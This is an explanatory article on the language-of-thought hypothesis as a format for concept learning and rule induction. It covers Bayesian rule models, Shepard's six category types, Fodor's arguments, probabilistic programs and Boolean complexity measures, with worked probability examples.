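# The language of thought as a format for concept learning and rule induction

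## Concept learning, rules and the question of format

Concept learning is learning to sort things into those that fall under a concept and those that do not. Often the learner must find a rule, and inferring a general rule from examples is called rule induction. To consider a rule, a learner must represent it in some form. Researchers disagree about whether that form is an inner symbolic language, a spoken language such as English, or the connection strengths of a neural network, with no explicitly stated rule. The idea of an inner symbolic language is called the language-of-thought hypothesis. It has ancient and medieval forerunners, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it its first book-length treatment in 1975, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

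In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) told participants that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language, showed them sets of coloured shapes and asked which shapes the word applied to. Suppose the first set holds a large blue circle, a small green square and a small yellow triangle, and only the circle is wudsy. The word could mean blue, circle, large, the largest thing in the set, or the only blue thing in the set. A second set holds a large blue square, a small blue triangle and a small green circle, and only the square is wudsy. This rules out "blue" and "the only blue thing in the set", because the triangle is also blue, and "circle", because the circle is not wudsy. "Large" and "the largest thing in the set" remain possible. A set with two large objects would distinguish them, as would a set whose largest object is only medium-sized.

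A few more examples would not reduce the list to one rule. "Large, or else yellow and a circle" fits both sets because neither contains a yellow circle, and adding clauses about other objects not yet seen produces more rules of this kind. The learner therefore needs a stock of candidate rules and a way to rank those that fit the examples.

### What rules consist of

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and regard this claim as relatively uncontroversial. A concept here is a mental representation used to sort things. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, distinguish concepts, which are in people's heads, from categories, which are the sets of things themselves, such as the set of all dogs. A hypothesis is a candidate rule, such as "wudsy means large", that the learner evaluates against the examples.

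Learners build hypotheses from primitives, which are the symbols and operations they have at the start and do not build from others. One primitive could be a test for whether an object is blue. Primitives need not be innate. As Piantadosi and colleagues point out, an adult in an experiment may bring operations learned in childhood. A grammar specifies which combinations are allowed and, in many models, how probable each one is.

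Two families of operation matter most. The Boolean connectives, "and", "or" and "not", combine true-or-false statements, as in "blue and not a circle". With these alone, a learner can judge each object only by its own features. The first-order quantifiers, "every object" and "some object", let a rule refer to the rest of the set. For example, an object is one of the tallest if every other object is the same height or shorter. Adding quantifiers increases a format's expressive power, the range of rules it can state. Boolean logic without quantifiers provably cannot express "tallest", however long the formula.

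### One rule in four formats

The format of a representation is how it is built and combined, as distinct from what it is about. The table shows one rule in four formats.

| Format | The rule |
|---|---|
| English sentence | An object is wudsy if it is blue or a circle. |
| Logical formula | ∀x (wudsy(x) ↔ blue(x) ∨ circle(x)) |
| Program | λx. (or (blue? x) (circle? x)) |
| Remembered examples | Blue square: yes. Green circle: yes. Green triangle: no. Yellow square: no. |

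The formula means "for every object x, x is wudsy exactly when x is blue or x is a circle". The program takes an object as input (marked by λx), runs two tests on it and returns "true" if either succeeds.

All four formats give the same answers for the objects in the last row, but they are not interchangeable. The English sentence leaves some doubt about a blue circle, because "or" in English sometimes means "one or the other but not both". The logical symbol has a fixed definition, under which the blue circle counts as wudsy. The remembered examples don't state a rule, so someone who relies on them has to compare each new object with the old ones. A yellow circle is then hard to classify, because it shares its shape with a wudsy object and its colour with one that is not wudsy. Under the other three formats, it is clearly wudsy.

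Pictures, maps and lists of numbers are formats too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of one. One can take the word "red" out of the phrase and leave the rest intact, whereas the red part of the picture is also the dog-shaped part. Programs are among the most flexible formats. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, argues that they are a strong candidate for a universal format, partly because a short program can define another structure, such as a network of linked points.

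Formats with the same expressive power can still differ in how long their rules are. A single connective called NAND, which is true unless both of its inputs are true, is enough to build every Boolean rule. But "A or B" then becomes (NAND (NAND A A) (NAND B B)), which takes three operations where a learner who has "or" needs one. Similarly, a learner with only "and", "or" and "not" needs four connectives to express "red or square, but not both" as "(red or square) and not (red and square)", while a learner with a primitive for "one but not both" (logicians write XOR) needs one. A rule's complexity therefore depends on the primitives. Piantadosi and colleagues use this to study experimentally which primitives people have. If people prefer rules that are short in their own format, then the rules they find easy are evidence about their primitives.

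### Ranking the candidates

Most of the models in this field rank hypotheses by Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory that says how far to believe a hypothesis after seeing some data. In symbols, with h for a hypothesis and d for the data:

P(h | d) ∝ P(h) × P(d | h)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the examples. It is proportional (∝) to the prior P(h), the probability of the hypothesis before any examples, times the likelihood P(d | h), the probability of those examples if the hypothesis is true. Dividing by the same product summed over all the hypotheses makes the posteriors add up to one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the examples appear only in the likelihood. Everything else that makes a learner favour one rule over another, such as past experience or a taste for simplicity, has to go into the prior.

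In the wudsy case, "large" and "large, or else yellow and a circle" predict the labels so far equally well, so the rules' relative probability depends only on their priors. Suppose the learner starts out thinking the short rule is a hundred times as probable as the long one. After two sets, that ratio is unchanged. Then the learner sees a small yellow circle labeled wudsy. If the learner assumes that one label in a hundred is wrong, this example makes the two rules almost equally probable, and a second one like it makes the long rule about a hundred times as probable as the short one.

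Real category problems pose the same trade-off less neatly. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) discusses nine objects from an older experiment, each with four yes-or-no features. Five of the objects belong to the category and four do not. The rule "the first feature is absent" is very short and classifies seven of the nine correctly. The rule "the first and third features are absent, or the second and fourth are" classifies all nine correctly but is four times as long. Which rule a learner should prefer depends on how much the learner trusts the category labels.

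### From Bruner's cards to Shepard's six types

*A Study of Thinking* (1956), by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin, was the main influence on the experimental study of rules. Behaviourist psychologists had treated concept learning as the fairly passive growth of an association between a stimulus and a response. Bruner's group gave people cards that varied in their borders and in the shape, colour and number of their figures. Participants picked cards one at a time, and after each choice the experimenter said whether the card fitted a hidden rule. As Goldstone and colleagues recount, people followed recognisable strategies in choosing cards, and Bruner's group concluded that they were actively forming and testing hypotheses. Later work showed that some rules are much harder to learn than others even when they mention the same features. "White and square" is easier than "if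 white then square", which is easier than "white if and only if square".

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins made the comparison systematic in 1961. They took eight objects that vary in three two-valued features and asked how hard it is to learn each way of dividing them into two groups of four. There are seventy such divisions, but they reduce to six types once one ignores which feature plays which part. With squares and triangles that are black or white and large or small, the types look like this:

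| Type | The four members of the category |
|---|---|
| I | The squares |
| II | The white squares and the black triangles |
| III | The small squares and the large black objects |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the features square, black and large |
| V | The squares, except that the large black square and the large black triangle change places |
| VI | Objects with one or all three of the features square, black and large |

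Type I depends on one feature and Type II on two. In Types III, IV and V, a rule about one feature sorts six of the eight objects correctly and leaves two exceptions. No such rule helps in Type VI, because changing any single feature moves an object into the other group, and many learners memorise all eight. Shepard and his co-authors found Type I the easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same level, and Type VI the hardest. They concluded that difficulty increases with the complexity of the rule. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a 1994 replication by Robert Nosofsky and colleagues that found the same order. Forty people learned each type, and each continued until they made no errors in four successive runs of eight trials or reached 400 trials.

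Type II's place in this order is surprising, and it does not always hold. The members of a Type IV category all resemble one another, while a Type II category can group a white square with a black triangle, which share neither colour nor shape. A learner who relied on overall resemblance should therefore find Type IV easier, and under some conditions people do. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested 288 participants with objects whose features are hard to attend to one at a time, and found that Type II lost its advantage. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, reports that its lead over Type IV also disappears when the objects are harder to analyse into parts. Older adults also find Type IV easier than Type II. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026)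 reproduces both the usual order and the older adults' reversal with a neural network that first learns to imitate a logical rule model and then trains further. Neither stage of training alone produces the reversal.

Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, review several more exceptions and consider only the two ends of the order, Type I and Type VI, fairly reliable. In their own experiments, the rules participants reported largely matched their performance, but they add that the classic shapes are unusually easy to describe with compact verbal rules. The 1961 order may therefore not hold for concepts in general.

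### Prototypes, exemplars and what they leave out

By the 1970s many psychologists had turned away from rules for good reasons, three of which Goldstone and colleagues list. First, definitions of everyday concepts are very hard to find. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no definition of "game" includes Frisbee, professional baseball and roulette but excludes wars and debates. Second, people disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a stroke is a disease, and even change their own answers when asked again later. Third, people don't treat all members of a category as equal. Most consider a robin a better example of a bird than an eagle, which is odd if both simply satisfy the definition.

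Prototype theories explain all of this easily. On Eleanor Rosch's account, a concept is organised around the features its members typically have, and people judge a new object by its similarity to that summary. The theory correctly predicts that people recognise typical members faster. Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people on distorted versions of a dot pattern. Afterwards, the participants classified the original pattern, which they had never seen, better than they classified new distortions of it.

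In exemplar theories, the learner stores individual cases rather than a summary and compares each new object with them. This explains why doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it looks like an earlier case, even if the resemblance lies in something they know to be irrelevant. Exemplar models that learn which features to attend to can also reproduce the usual order of difficulty for Shepard's six types without any rules. These models had predicted the result that Nosofsky and Palmeri found when people could not easily separate the features.

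The argument between the two camps has largely ended without either side winning. Shea (2024) reports in *Concepts* that researchers widely accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and small theories of how things work, sometimes all for the same subject matter. Piantadosi and colleagues grant that most human concepts may not take the form of logical rules.

Some concepts clearly need something like a rule, though. No number of typical cases can settle whether 91 is a prime number, or whether two girls are half-sisters, which requires that they share exactly one parent. Prototypes are also hard to combine. A typical pet is like a dog and a typical fish is like a salmon, but a typical pet fish is more like a goldfish, and no simple way of merging the first two prototypes yields the third. Goodman and colleagues make the stronger claim that similarity-based theories do not explain at all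 how simple concepts combine into complex ones. They also answer the objection about typicality. A learner who is undecided between several sharp rules will give graded judgements, because an object that satisfies most of those rules is more likely to be an instance of the concept than one that satisfies only a few.

Experiments also suggest that people can set similarity aside. Lance Rips asked participants to imagine a round object three inches across. They tended to judge it more similar to a quarter, the American coin, but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because quarters come in only one size. The effect is fragile. When other experimenters described the object in more detail, people tended to choose the quarter for both judgments.

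### Three views of the format

On the language-of-thought view, a learner states hypotheses in an inner symbolic language with its own primitives and grammar, and learns a concept by finding an expression in that language that accounts well for the examples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens this inner language to a computer's machine language and the formal languages of logic. The inner language is distinct from natural languages such as Spanish and Haitian Creole.

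On the natural-language view, hypotheses are sentences in a language that people speak or sign. An English speaker who suspects that wudsy things are the largest in their set is testing something like the sentence "Wudsy things are the largest in their set." Models based on this view typically use a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, to write candidate sentences, and then check those sentences against the examples.

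On the neural-network view, the learner has connection strengths rather than written hypotheses, and training adjusts these strengths until the network labels new objects correctly. Such a network can behave as if it followed a rule even though no part of it explicitly represents the rule.

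## The argument for an inner symbolic language

The best-known argument for an inner symbolic language, which Fodor made in *The Language of Thought* (1975), is about children who cannot yet speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes Fodor's case as an inference to the best explanation, which starts from the best scientific theories of the day. At the time, psychologists described concept learning much as Bruner's group had, as forming and testing hypotheses. Fodor asked what language a learner could state those hypotheses in.

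### A child's first words

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To learn a concept, or what a word applies to, is to form hypotheses about it and confirm or reject them in the light of examples.
2. A learner who forms and tests a hypothesis must represent it.
3. A child learning its first words cannot state hypotheses about them in the language it has yet to learn.
4. The child therefore has an inner language, prior to any natural language, in which it can state them.

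Suppose a child hears people use "dog" for a terrier and a spaniel but not for a cat. To learn the word, the child has to arrive at something like "'dog' applies to a thing if that thing is a dog". The child cannot think this in English, because "dog" is the word it is trying to learn. It must already have some other symbol that picks out dogs.

This seems to start a regress, because if learning a language requires a prior language, learning the prior language would require another. Fodor answered that nobody learns the inner language. A computer can run programs written in many languages because it translates them into a machine language that its designers built in, and on Fodor's view the brain has something similar. Inner sentences need not look like written ones. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, a row of electrical switches can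 encode a sentence just as ink on paper can.

The claim that concept learning is hypothesis testing is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. It fits the adults in Bruner's experiments, who chose their cards strategically and knew that there was a rule to find, but a toddler who hears "dog" doesn't know that there is a rule. Fodor accepted the claim largely because he saw no workable alternative, but others have since proposed some. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Susan Carey holds that people can learn concepts without testing hypotheses. A neural network can also learn to tell dogs from cats without stating any hypothesis. These alternatives don't refute Fodor's claim about children, but they mean that the claim needs separate evidence for each kind of learner.

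It is hard to deny that a learner must represent the hypotheses it tests, but a representation need not have parts, as a sentence does. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defend the language-of-thought hypothesis in *The best game in town*, yet they note that even a very simple neural network could represent "John smokes" with a single node. The argument for an inner language therefore also needs a reason to think that hypotheses have parts that learners recombine.

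The claim that children cannot state hypotheses in a language they have yet to learn is true of their first few words. It weakens with each new word, because a child who knows "big" and "dog" could use them to work out "wolf". The developmental psychologist Fei Xu, in a commentary on the article by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, suspects that words matter even in the first year. In experiments by Xu and Carey, a duck and a ball came out from behind a screen, one at a time. Twelve-month-olds then expected two objects behind it, but ten-month-olds did not. Infants have heard many nouns by twelve months, so learning those nouns could be what gives them concepts such as "duck" in a language-like form.

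In their reply to commentaries, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) point to experiments in which even four-month-olds succeed after seeing what each object is for, such as a marker drawing or a knife cutting. Young infants may therefore have the concepts but not always use them to keep track of objects. They grant that the evidence about infants under twelve months is not decisive.

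Even if Fodor is right about infants, the adults who learn "wudsy" already speak English, so they may have an inner language without using it for this task. Fodor later argued that nobody ever learns a concept, but Margolis and Laurence (2011) dispute this in *Learning Matters*.

### Productivity and systematicity

The arguments from productivity and systematicity are meant to supply the missing reason for thinking that hypotheses have parts.

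Productivity is the capacity to think an unlimited number of new thoughts with a limited stock of concepts. Rule learning shows why this might require combining concepts. Three yes-or-no features, such as square, black and large, define eight kinds of object and 256 possible categories, since each kind can be in or out (2⁸ = 256). Five features define 32 kinds of object and more than four billion categories. Nobody could store four billion hypotheses in advance, but a learner with five feature tests and the operations "and", "or" and "not" can build any of them on demand. Rules that refer to other objects can be extended without limit. A category might include objects that touch the largest object, or objects that touch something that touches the largest object, and so on. Fodor argued that finite means can produce unlimited thoughts only by combining symbols with rules that can be applied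 repeatedly.

Critics reply that nobody has infinitely many thoughts, because memory and lifespans are limited. Defenders distinguish the thoughts that the machinery of thought would allow from those a person has in a lifetime. This dispute matters little for rule learning, because 32 kinds of object already allow about four billion categories, too many to store as separate hypotheses. A more serious difficulty is that a learner could record any one of these categories without a rule, by labelling each of the 32 kinds as in or out. But such a record, like any list of remembered examples, would not cover new kinds of object. Productivity therefore supports an inner language mainly to the extent that people extend new categories in ways that similarity to remembered cases cannot explain.

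In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn put forward the argument from systematicity, which does not assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts. In general, someone who can think that *a* stands in some relation to *b* can also think that *b* stands in that relation to *a*. For example, someone who can learn that a picture is "wudsy" if it shows a circle above a square can presumably also learn that a picture is wudsy if it shows a square above a circle. If people build thoughts from symbols, this is to be expected, because both rules contain the same symbols in a different order. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the evidence comes mostly from introspection and from the sentences people understand, which does not help in studying infants or other animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore also stated the argument in terms of what a creature can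 learn.

A mental map would also allow the same two rules, since one could swap the markers for the circle and the square. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept, following the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, that maps also have parts that combine into larger wholes. A rule containing "or" is a better test, because an ordinary map cannot show that one of two things is true without showing which. Neural networks pose a separate challenge, though Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network could simply be the hardware that runs a language of thought.

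### Six properties of a language-like format

Partly for these reasons, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat productivity and systematicity as good evidence for a language of thought but do not require either. They characterise it by six other properties, which experimenters can look for one at a time.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One can remove a part and leave the others intact. | Dropping "square" from "blue square" leaves "blue". |
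| Role-filler independence | A symbol stays the same in every role, and a role stays the same whatever fills it. | "Circle" is the same symbol in "circle above square" and "square above circle". |
| Predicate–argument structure | Applying a predicate to something yields a thought that is true or false. | "This object is blue." |
| Logical operators | The format has symbols for operations such as "not", "and", "or" and "if". | "Blue or a circle" |
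| Inferential promiscuity | The mind can use the representation in inferences automatically, without natural language. | From "it is blue or a circle" and "it is not blue" to "it is a circle" |
| Abstract conceptual content | A symbol can stand for a category without any sensory detail. | "Bottle", with no particular shape or colour |

A format does not need all six properties to count as a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat them as a "homeostatic property cluster", a notion that the philosopher Richard Boyd applied to natural kinds such as species. Members of a species share many traits, few of them essential, and finding some of these traits makes the others more likely. The six properties might occur together because each makes abstract thinking about any subject more powerful, so evolution would tend to favour them as a set. The cluster also supports an argument for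 a language of thought. Evidence that representations have separable parts is very different from evidence that they have abstract content, and if both keep appearing in the same place, a shared language-like format would explain why.

The wudsy experiments are part of the evidence, because models with built-in logical operations matched people's learning better than models without them. But most of the evidence comes from studies of vision, infants, animals and quick judgements, where spoken language should help least.

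### Memory, hidden rewards and penguins

Psychologists think that the visual system keeps a temporary record, called an object file, of each object a person is watching. People can remember a book's colour but forget whether it was open or closed, or the reverse. They also mistakenly attach one object's features to another. If an object file were like a picture of a red dog, it should be harder to lose or misplace one feature without the others. Similar effects persist when participants keep repeating words, which makes it hard for them to name the objects silently. Object files also seem to hold abstract information. After a picture of an apple appears on a moving object, people recognise the word "apple" faster on that object, but "bread" does not speed recognition of "butter".

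The philosopher Ned Block objects that these findings concern working memory, and that perception itself is picture-like. This would matter little for rule learning, because a learner has to keep examples in memory to compare them. Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery complain that role-filler independence is too easy to find if mixing up two objects' colours is enough to demonstrate it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that the results could have been different. Researchers originally thought that memory stored an object's features as a unit, in which case people would tend to forget the features together and would not swap them one by one.

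Some of the evidence for logical operators comes from tasks with hidden rewards. In the simplest task, an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, choose the other cup. They may be reasoning "A or B; not A; therefore B". But they could also think "maybe A" and "maybe B" separately, and drop the first thought when they see that cup A is empty. Mody and Carey therefore used four cups in two pairs, with a treat in each pair. When one cup is shown to be empty, its partner is certain to hold a treat, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance. Children of two and a half fail this version, and older children do better. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial of a modified version, in which guessing would have succeeded a third of the time.

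Carey doubts that the younger children use "or", and proposes that they imagine one possibility at a time. This would explain why children up to the age of three often choose the certain cup only about half the time. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suspect that the tasks overload the children's memory. They cite an experiment by Alderete and Xu with transparent gumball machines, in which three-year-olds picked the right machine about 90 per cent of the time. Irene Canudas-Grabolosa, Ana Martín-Salguero and Luca Bonatti also favour the hypothesis but are less confident. They contributed to research on twelve-month-olds, whose eye movements and pupil responses resembled those of adults reasoning by exclusion, but they think it is still unclear whether the infants represented "A or B", "maybe A, maybe B" or an unknown object.

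Adults seem to register logical form even when it interferes with their task. "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. When experimenters ask only whether the conclusion is true, people take longer to reject "penguins fly" after this argument than after an invalid one. People remain sensitive to logical form when a second task occupies their working memory, which suggests that they process it automatically.

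Lupyan argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that if logical operators underlie so much of human thinking, people should find it much easier to reason by rules than they do. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute many errors to how the mind handles beliefs rather than to their format, and add that the inner operators may differ from those of formal logic. Both points are reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis harder to test, because mistakes no longer count against it while sensitivity to logic still counts in its favour.

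### Whether other formats could do the same

Attah and Machery mainly object to the inference from the six properties to a language of thought. By Bayes' rule, evidence supports a hypothesis only if its rivals predict that evidence less well. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that minds also use images, maps, associations and perhaps network-like systems, so they need to show that these are unlikely to produce the same properties. Attah and Machery argue that neural networks produce several of them together, citing the language model BERT, whose outputs show role-filler independence and predicate–argument structure. They also find only four of the six properties in the evidence on object files, and three in the evidence on people's automatic likes and dislikes.

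Quilty-Dunn and colleagues invite their critics to name a specific alternative for each finding and show that it explains the data better. This demand is fair when the alternative is a picture-like format, which predicts that features should fade together. It is less effective against neural networks, because the original article allows that networks might come to match human performance, perhaps by implementing the core features of a language of thought. Another group of commentators asked whether the six properties make up the language of thought or are only signs of a deeper mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that they do not know, though they work on the assumption that there is a deeper reason.

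In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers accepts that mental representations have structure, an idea he traces to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. He rejects Fodor's further claim that thinking is computation over symbols. On this view, a hypothesis in rule learning could have separate parts for "blue", "or" and "circle", while the processes that propose and revise it operate on something finer than these parts, such as the activity of many units in a network. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that combining symbols is itself a form of computation, even if a network carries it out.

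### Concepts as probabilistic programs

The probabilistic version of the hypothesis builds chance into the language, which is meant to explain how sharp symbols can produce judgements that come in degrees. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, start from the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's mathematical system for defining functions and applying them to inputs. They add one operation, a random choice between two expressions. An expression can then give different results on different runs, and the frequencies of those results form a probability distribution. In Church, a programming language that puts this into a convenient form, (flip 0.7) comes out true 70 per cent of the time. Goodman and colleagues propose such a language as a framework for modelling all human concepts, each of which would be a function in a probabilistic program.

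One of their examples is a deliberately false theory of eye colour. In one case out of ten, the program picks blue or brown at random. Otherwise it picks one of the person's parents at random and copies that parent's colour, which it works out in the same way. It stores each answer, so that Bob's eyes do not change colour when someone asks about them twice. If both of Bob's parents have blue eyes, the probability that Bob does is

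0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

The probability is 0.5 with one blue-eyed parent and 0.05 with none. The symbols "blue" and "brown" are as sharply defined as any in logic, and the graded probabilities come from the random choices.

The same program also supports reasoning from effects to causes, so the learner needs no separate rule for guessing a father's eye colour from his son's. Suppose someone knows that Bob has blue eyes and knows nothing about his parents, who are unrelated. Before taking Bob's eye colour into account, each parent is equally likely to have blue or brown eyes. If the father's eyes are blue, Bob has blue eyes with probability 0.725, the average of 0.95 and 0.5. If the father's eyes are brown, the probability is 0.275. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.725 that the father has blue eyes.

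Uncertainty about which sharp rule is correct also produces graded judgements. A learner who gives a probability of 0.7 to "wudsy" meaning "large" and 0.3 to it meaning "the largest in the set" will think it 70 per cent likely that a large object with a larger neighbour is wudsy. This uncertainty cannot explain why people rate a robin a better example of a bird than an eagle, since they are certain that both are birds. A probabilistic program might explain it, for example by generating robin-like birds more often.

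Goodman and colleagues also state a theorem that the lambda calculus with random choice can represent any computable probability distribution. This expressive power makes the general thesis nearly impossible to refute, because whatever pattern of judgements people produce, some program will reproduce it, provided that the pattern is computable. To test the idea, researchers have to commit to particular primitives and to a prior over the programs that people can build from them.

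## How a logical rule-induction model works

The simplest models of rule learning represent hypotheses as Boolean formulas and prefer short formulas that fit the examples. They grew out of a conjecture by Shepard and his co-authors that concepts with more complex rules are harder to learn. The six types of concept they studied provided only a weak test of this conjecture.

### Difficulty and the shortest formula

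Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, made the conjecture measurable by defining the Boolean complexity of a concept as the length of the shortest formula that picks out exactly the same objects. Length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. "Not black" counts as one mention, and connectives are not counted. If every object is either black or white, "(square and black) or (square and white)" means the same as "square", so its complexity is 1. "(Square and black) or (triangle and white)" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

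Feldman's measure captures how far a learner can compress a concept. A learner can always state a rule by listing the category's members. For each of Shepard's categories, that list takes 12 feature mentions, because there are four members with three features each. Feldman reduced the lists for Types I to VI to 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 mentions, which matches their order of difficulty for people.

To test the idea on more than six concepts, Feldman used all 41 types of concept with three or four features and between two and four members. These fall into six families, one of which is Shepard's. Between 20 and 57 people worked on each family. They learned to recognise species of "amoeba" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each species, a screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the family, with the examples in the upper half and the non-examples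 in the lower half. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and said which belonged to the species. Since they had already seen every amoeba, they had to find a compact way of remembering them rather than guess how the rule applied to new cases.

Accuracy fell steadily as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples" than when the larger group was, although a concept and its opposite always have the same complexity. Together the two factors explained about half of the variation in performance (R² = 0.50). Within single families, the R² for complexity ranged from 0.37 to 0.98. The high values may overstate the fit, because two of the families contain only three types each, and a straight line easily fits three points. With four features, much more of the variation remained unexplained.

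Feldman used the effect of group size to explain why people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules, a well-known result from the 1960s. On his account, "and" is easier because its positive examples form the smaller group. "Black and square" covers one of the four combinations of colour and shape, while "black or square" covers three. Many psychologists had concluded from the result that logical complexity does not predict difficulty, since both kinds of rule mention two features.

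### Shorter formulas than Feldman's

Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman relied on approximate methods such as factoring. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, applied a procedure based partly on a standard technique for simplifying Boolean formulas and found shorter formulas for some of Shepard's types. For Type III, the small squares and the large black objects can be written as "(small and square) or (large and black)", which takes four mentions, while Feldman's formula took six. Type IV can be written as "(large and (square or black)) or (square and black)", which takes five. With these values, the measure no longer predicts the order of difficulty, because it puts Type III level with Type II and separates Types III, IV and V, which people find about equally hard.

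*Recognition vs Reverse Engineering in Boolean Concepts Learning* (Shafat and Levin, 2012) lists the old and new values alongside a different measure that Vigo proposed later.

| Type | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Vigo's structural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1.66 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2.00 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2.14 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 2.14 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 2.34 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 4.00 |

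The last column does not depend on formulas at all. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, asks how much of a category survives when one feature of every member changes to its opposite. If the category is the squares, changing their colour or size leaves them all in the category, and changing their shape takes them all out. The shares that stay in are therefore 1, 1 and 0. For a category with p members and shares s₁, s₂ and s₃, the structural complexity is

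p / (1 + √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)).

For the squares this is 4 / (1 + √2), or 1.66. In Type VI any change takes every member out of the category, so the value is 4. Vigo reports that the measure also predicts difficulty well across Feldman's 41 types, including the effect of group size, without adjustable parameters.

Feldman also moved away from formula length. As Shafat and Levin describe it, his 2006 measure breaks a concept down into regularities that involve one feature, two features or more, and averages their complexity. So the broad finding that people find irregular categories harder has held up better than the formula lengths that first supported it, and the difficulty need not come from the length of a mental sentence.

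A measure of difficulty assigns one number to a finished concept. Even a perfect measure would not specify what a learner should believe after three examples, or how they should classify a new object. To specify these, a model has to assign probabilities to individual rules and revise them as examples arrive.

### A small grammar at work

A grammar can supply those probabilities. For example, a learner might build a rule by making random choices. With probability 0.6, the rule is a single feature, with circle, triangle, blue and green equally likely. With probability 0.2 it joins two further rules with "and", with probability 0.15 it joins two with "or", and with probability 0.05 it applies "not" to one. The learner builds each further rule by the same procedure.

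The prior of a rule is the product of the probabilities of the choices that produce it:

- "circle": 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15
- "blue": 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15
- "circle and blue": 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0045
- "circle or blue": 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.003375

Long formulas have low probability because every extra symbol requires another choice, and each choice has a probability below one. The model therefore needs no separate preference for short rules. The grammar can produce formulas of any length, but each choice opens only 0.75 new gaps on average, so the process ends, typically after a few symbols.

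Now the learner sees three objects. A blue circle belongs to the category, while a green circle and a blue triangle do not. Suppose that each label follows the true rule with probability 0.9. "Circle" fits the labels of the blue circle and the blue triangle but not the green circle, so its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. "Blue" also fails to fit one label. "Circle and blue" fits all three, and "circle or blue" fails to fit two. If these four are the only candidates, the posteriors are as follows.

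| Rule | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior after three examples | Posterior after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.01215 | 44% | 23% |
| blue | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.01215 | 44% | 23% |
| circle and blue | 0.0045 | 0.729 | 0.00328 | 12% | 55% |
| circle or blue | 0.003375 | 0.009 | 0.00003 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

The products add up to 0.02761, and dividing each by that total gives the first column of posteriors. "Circle and blue" is the only rule that fits all three examples, but its posterior is just 12 per cent because its prior is 33 times lower than that of "circle", and one mistake lowers a rule's likelihood only by a factor of nine (0.729 / 0.081 = 9).

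The last column shows the result if the learner sees the same three examples again with the same labels, which squares each likelihood. The prior times the likelihood is then 0.0045 × 0.729² = 0.00239 for "circle and blue" and 0.15 × 0.081² = 0.00098 each for "circle" and "blue", so the longer rule's share rises to 55 per cent. A third round would raise it to 92 per cent. Each round multiplies the longer rule's odds against each shorter rule by nine, while the prior is applied only once, so a preference for simplicity can delay the right answer without ruling it out.

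The delay is shorter when the learner trusts the labels more. If the learner assumed that only one label in a hundred was wrong, "circle and blue" would already have a probability of 60 per cent after the first three examples. If it assumed that labels were never wrong, the probability would be 100 per cent, because the other three rules would be impossible.

To classify a new object, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of the rules that include it. After three examples, a new green circle has a 44 per cent chance of belonging to the category, because "circle" and "circle or blue" include it and the other two rules do not. After six examples, the chance falls to 23 per cent.

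The example uses only four rules to keep the arithmetic short, but the grammar allows infinitely many. It also generates "blue and circle", a different formula with the same meaning and prior as the combined rule. Counting both formulas would raise the concept's probability from 12 to 21 per cent after three examples. A concept's probability therefore depends partly on how many formulas in the grammar express it.

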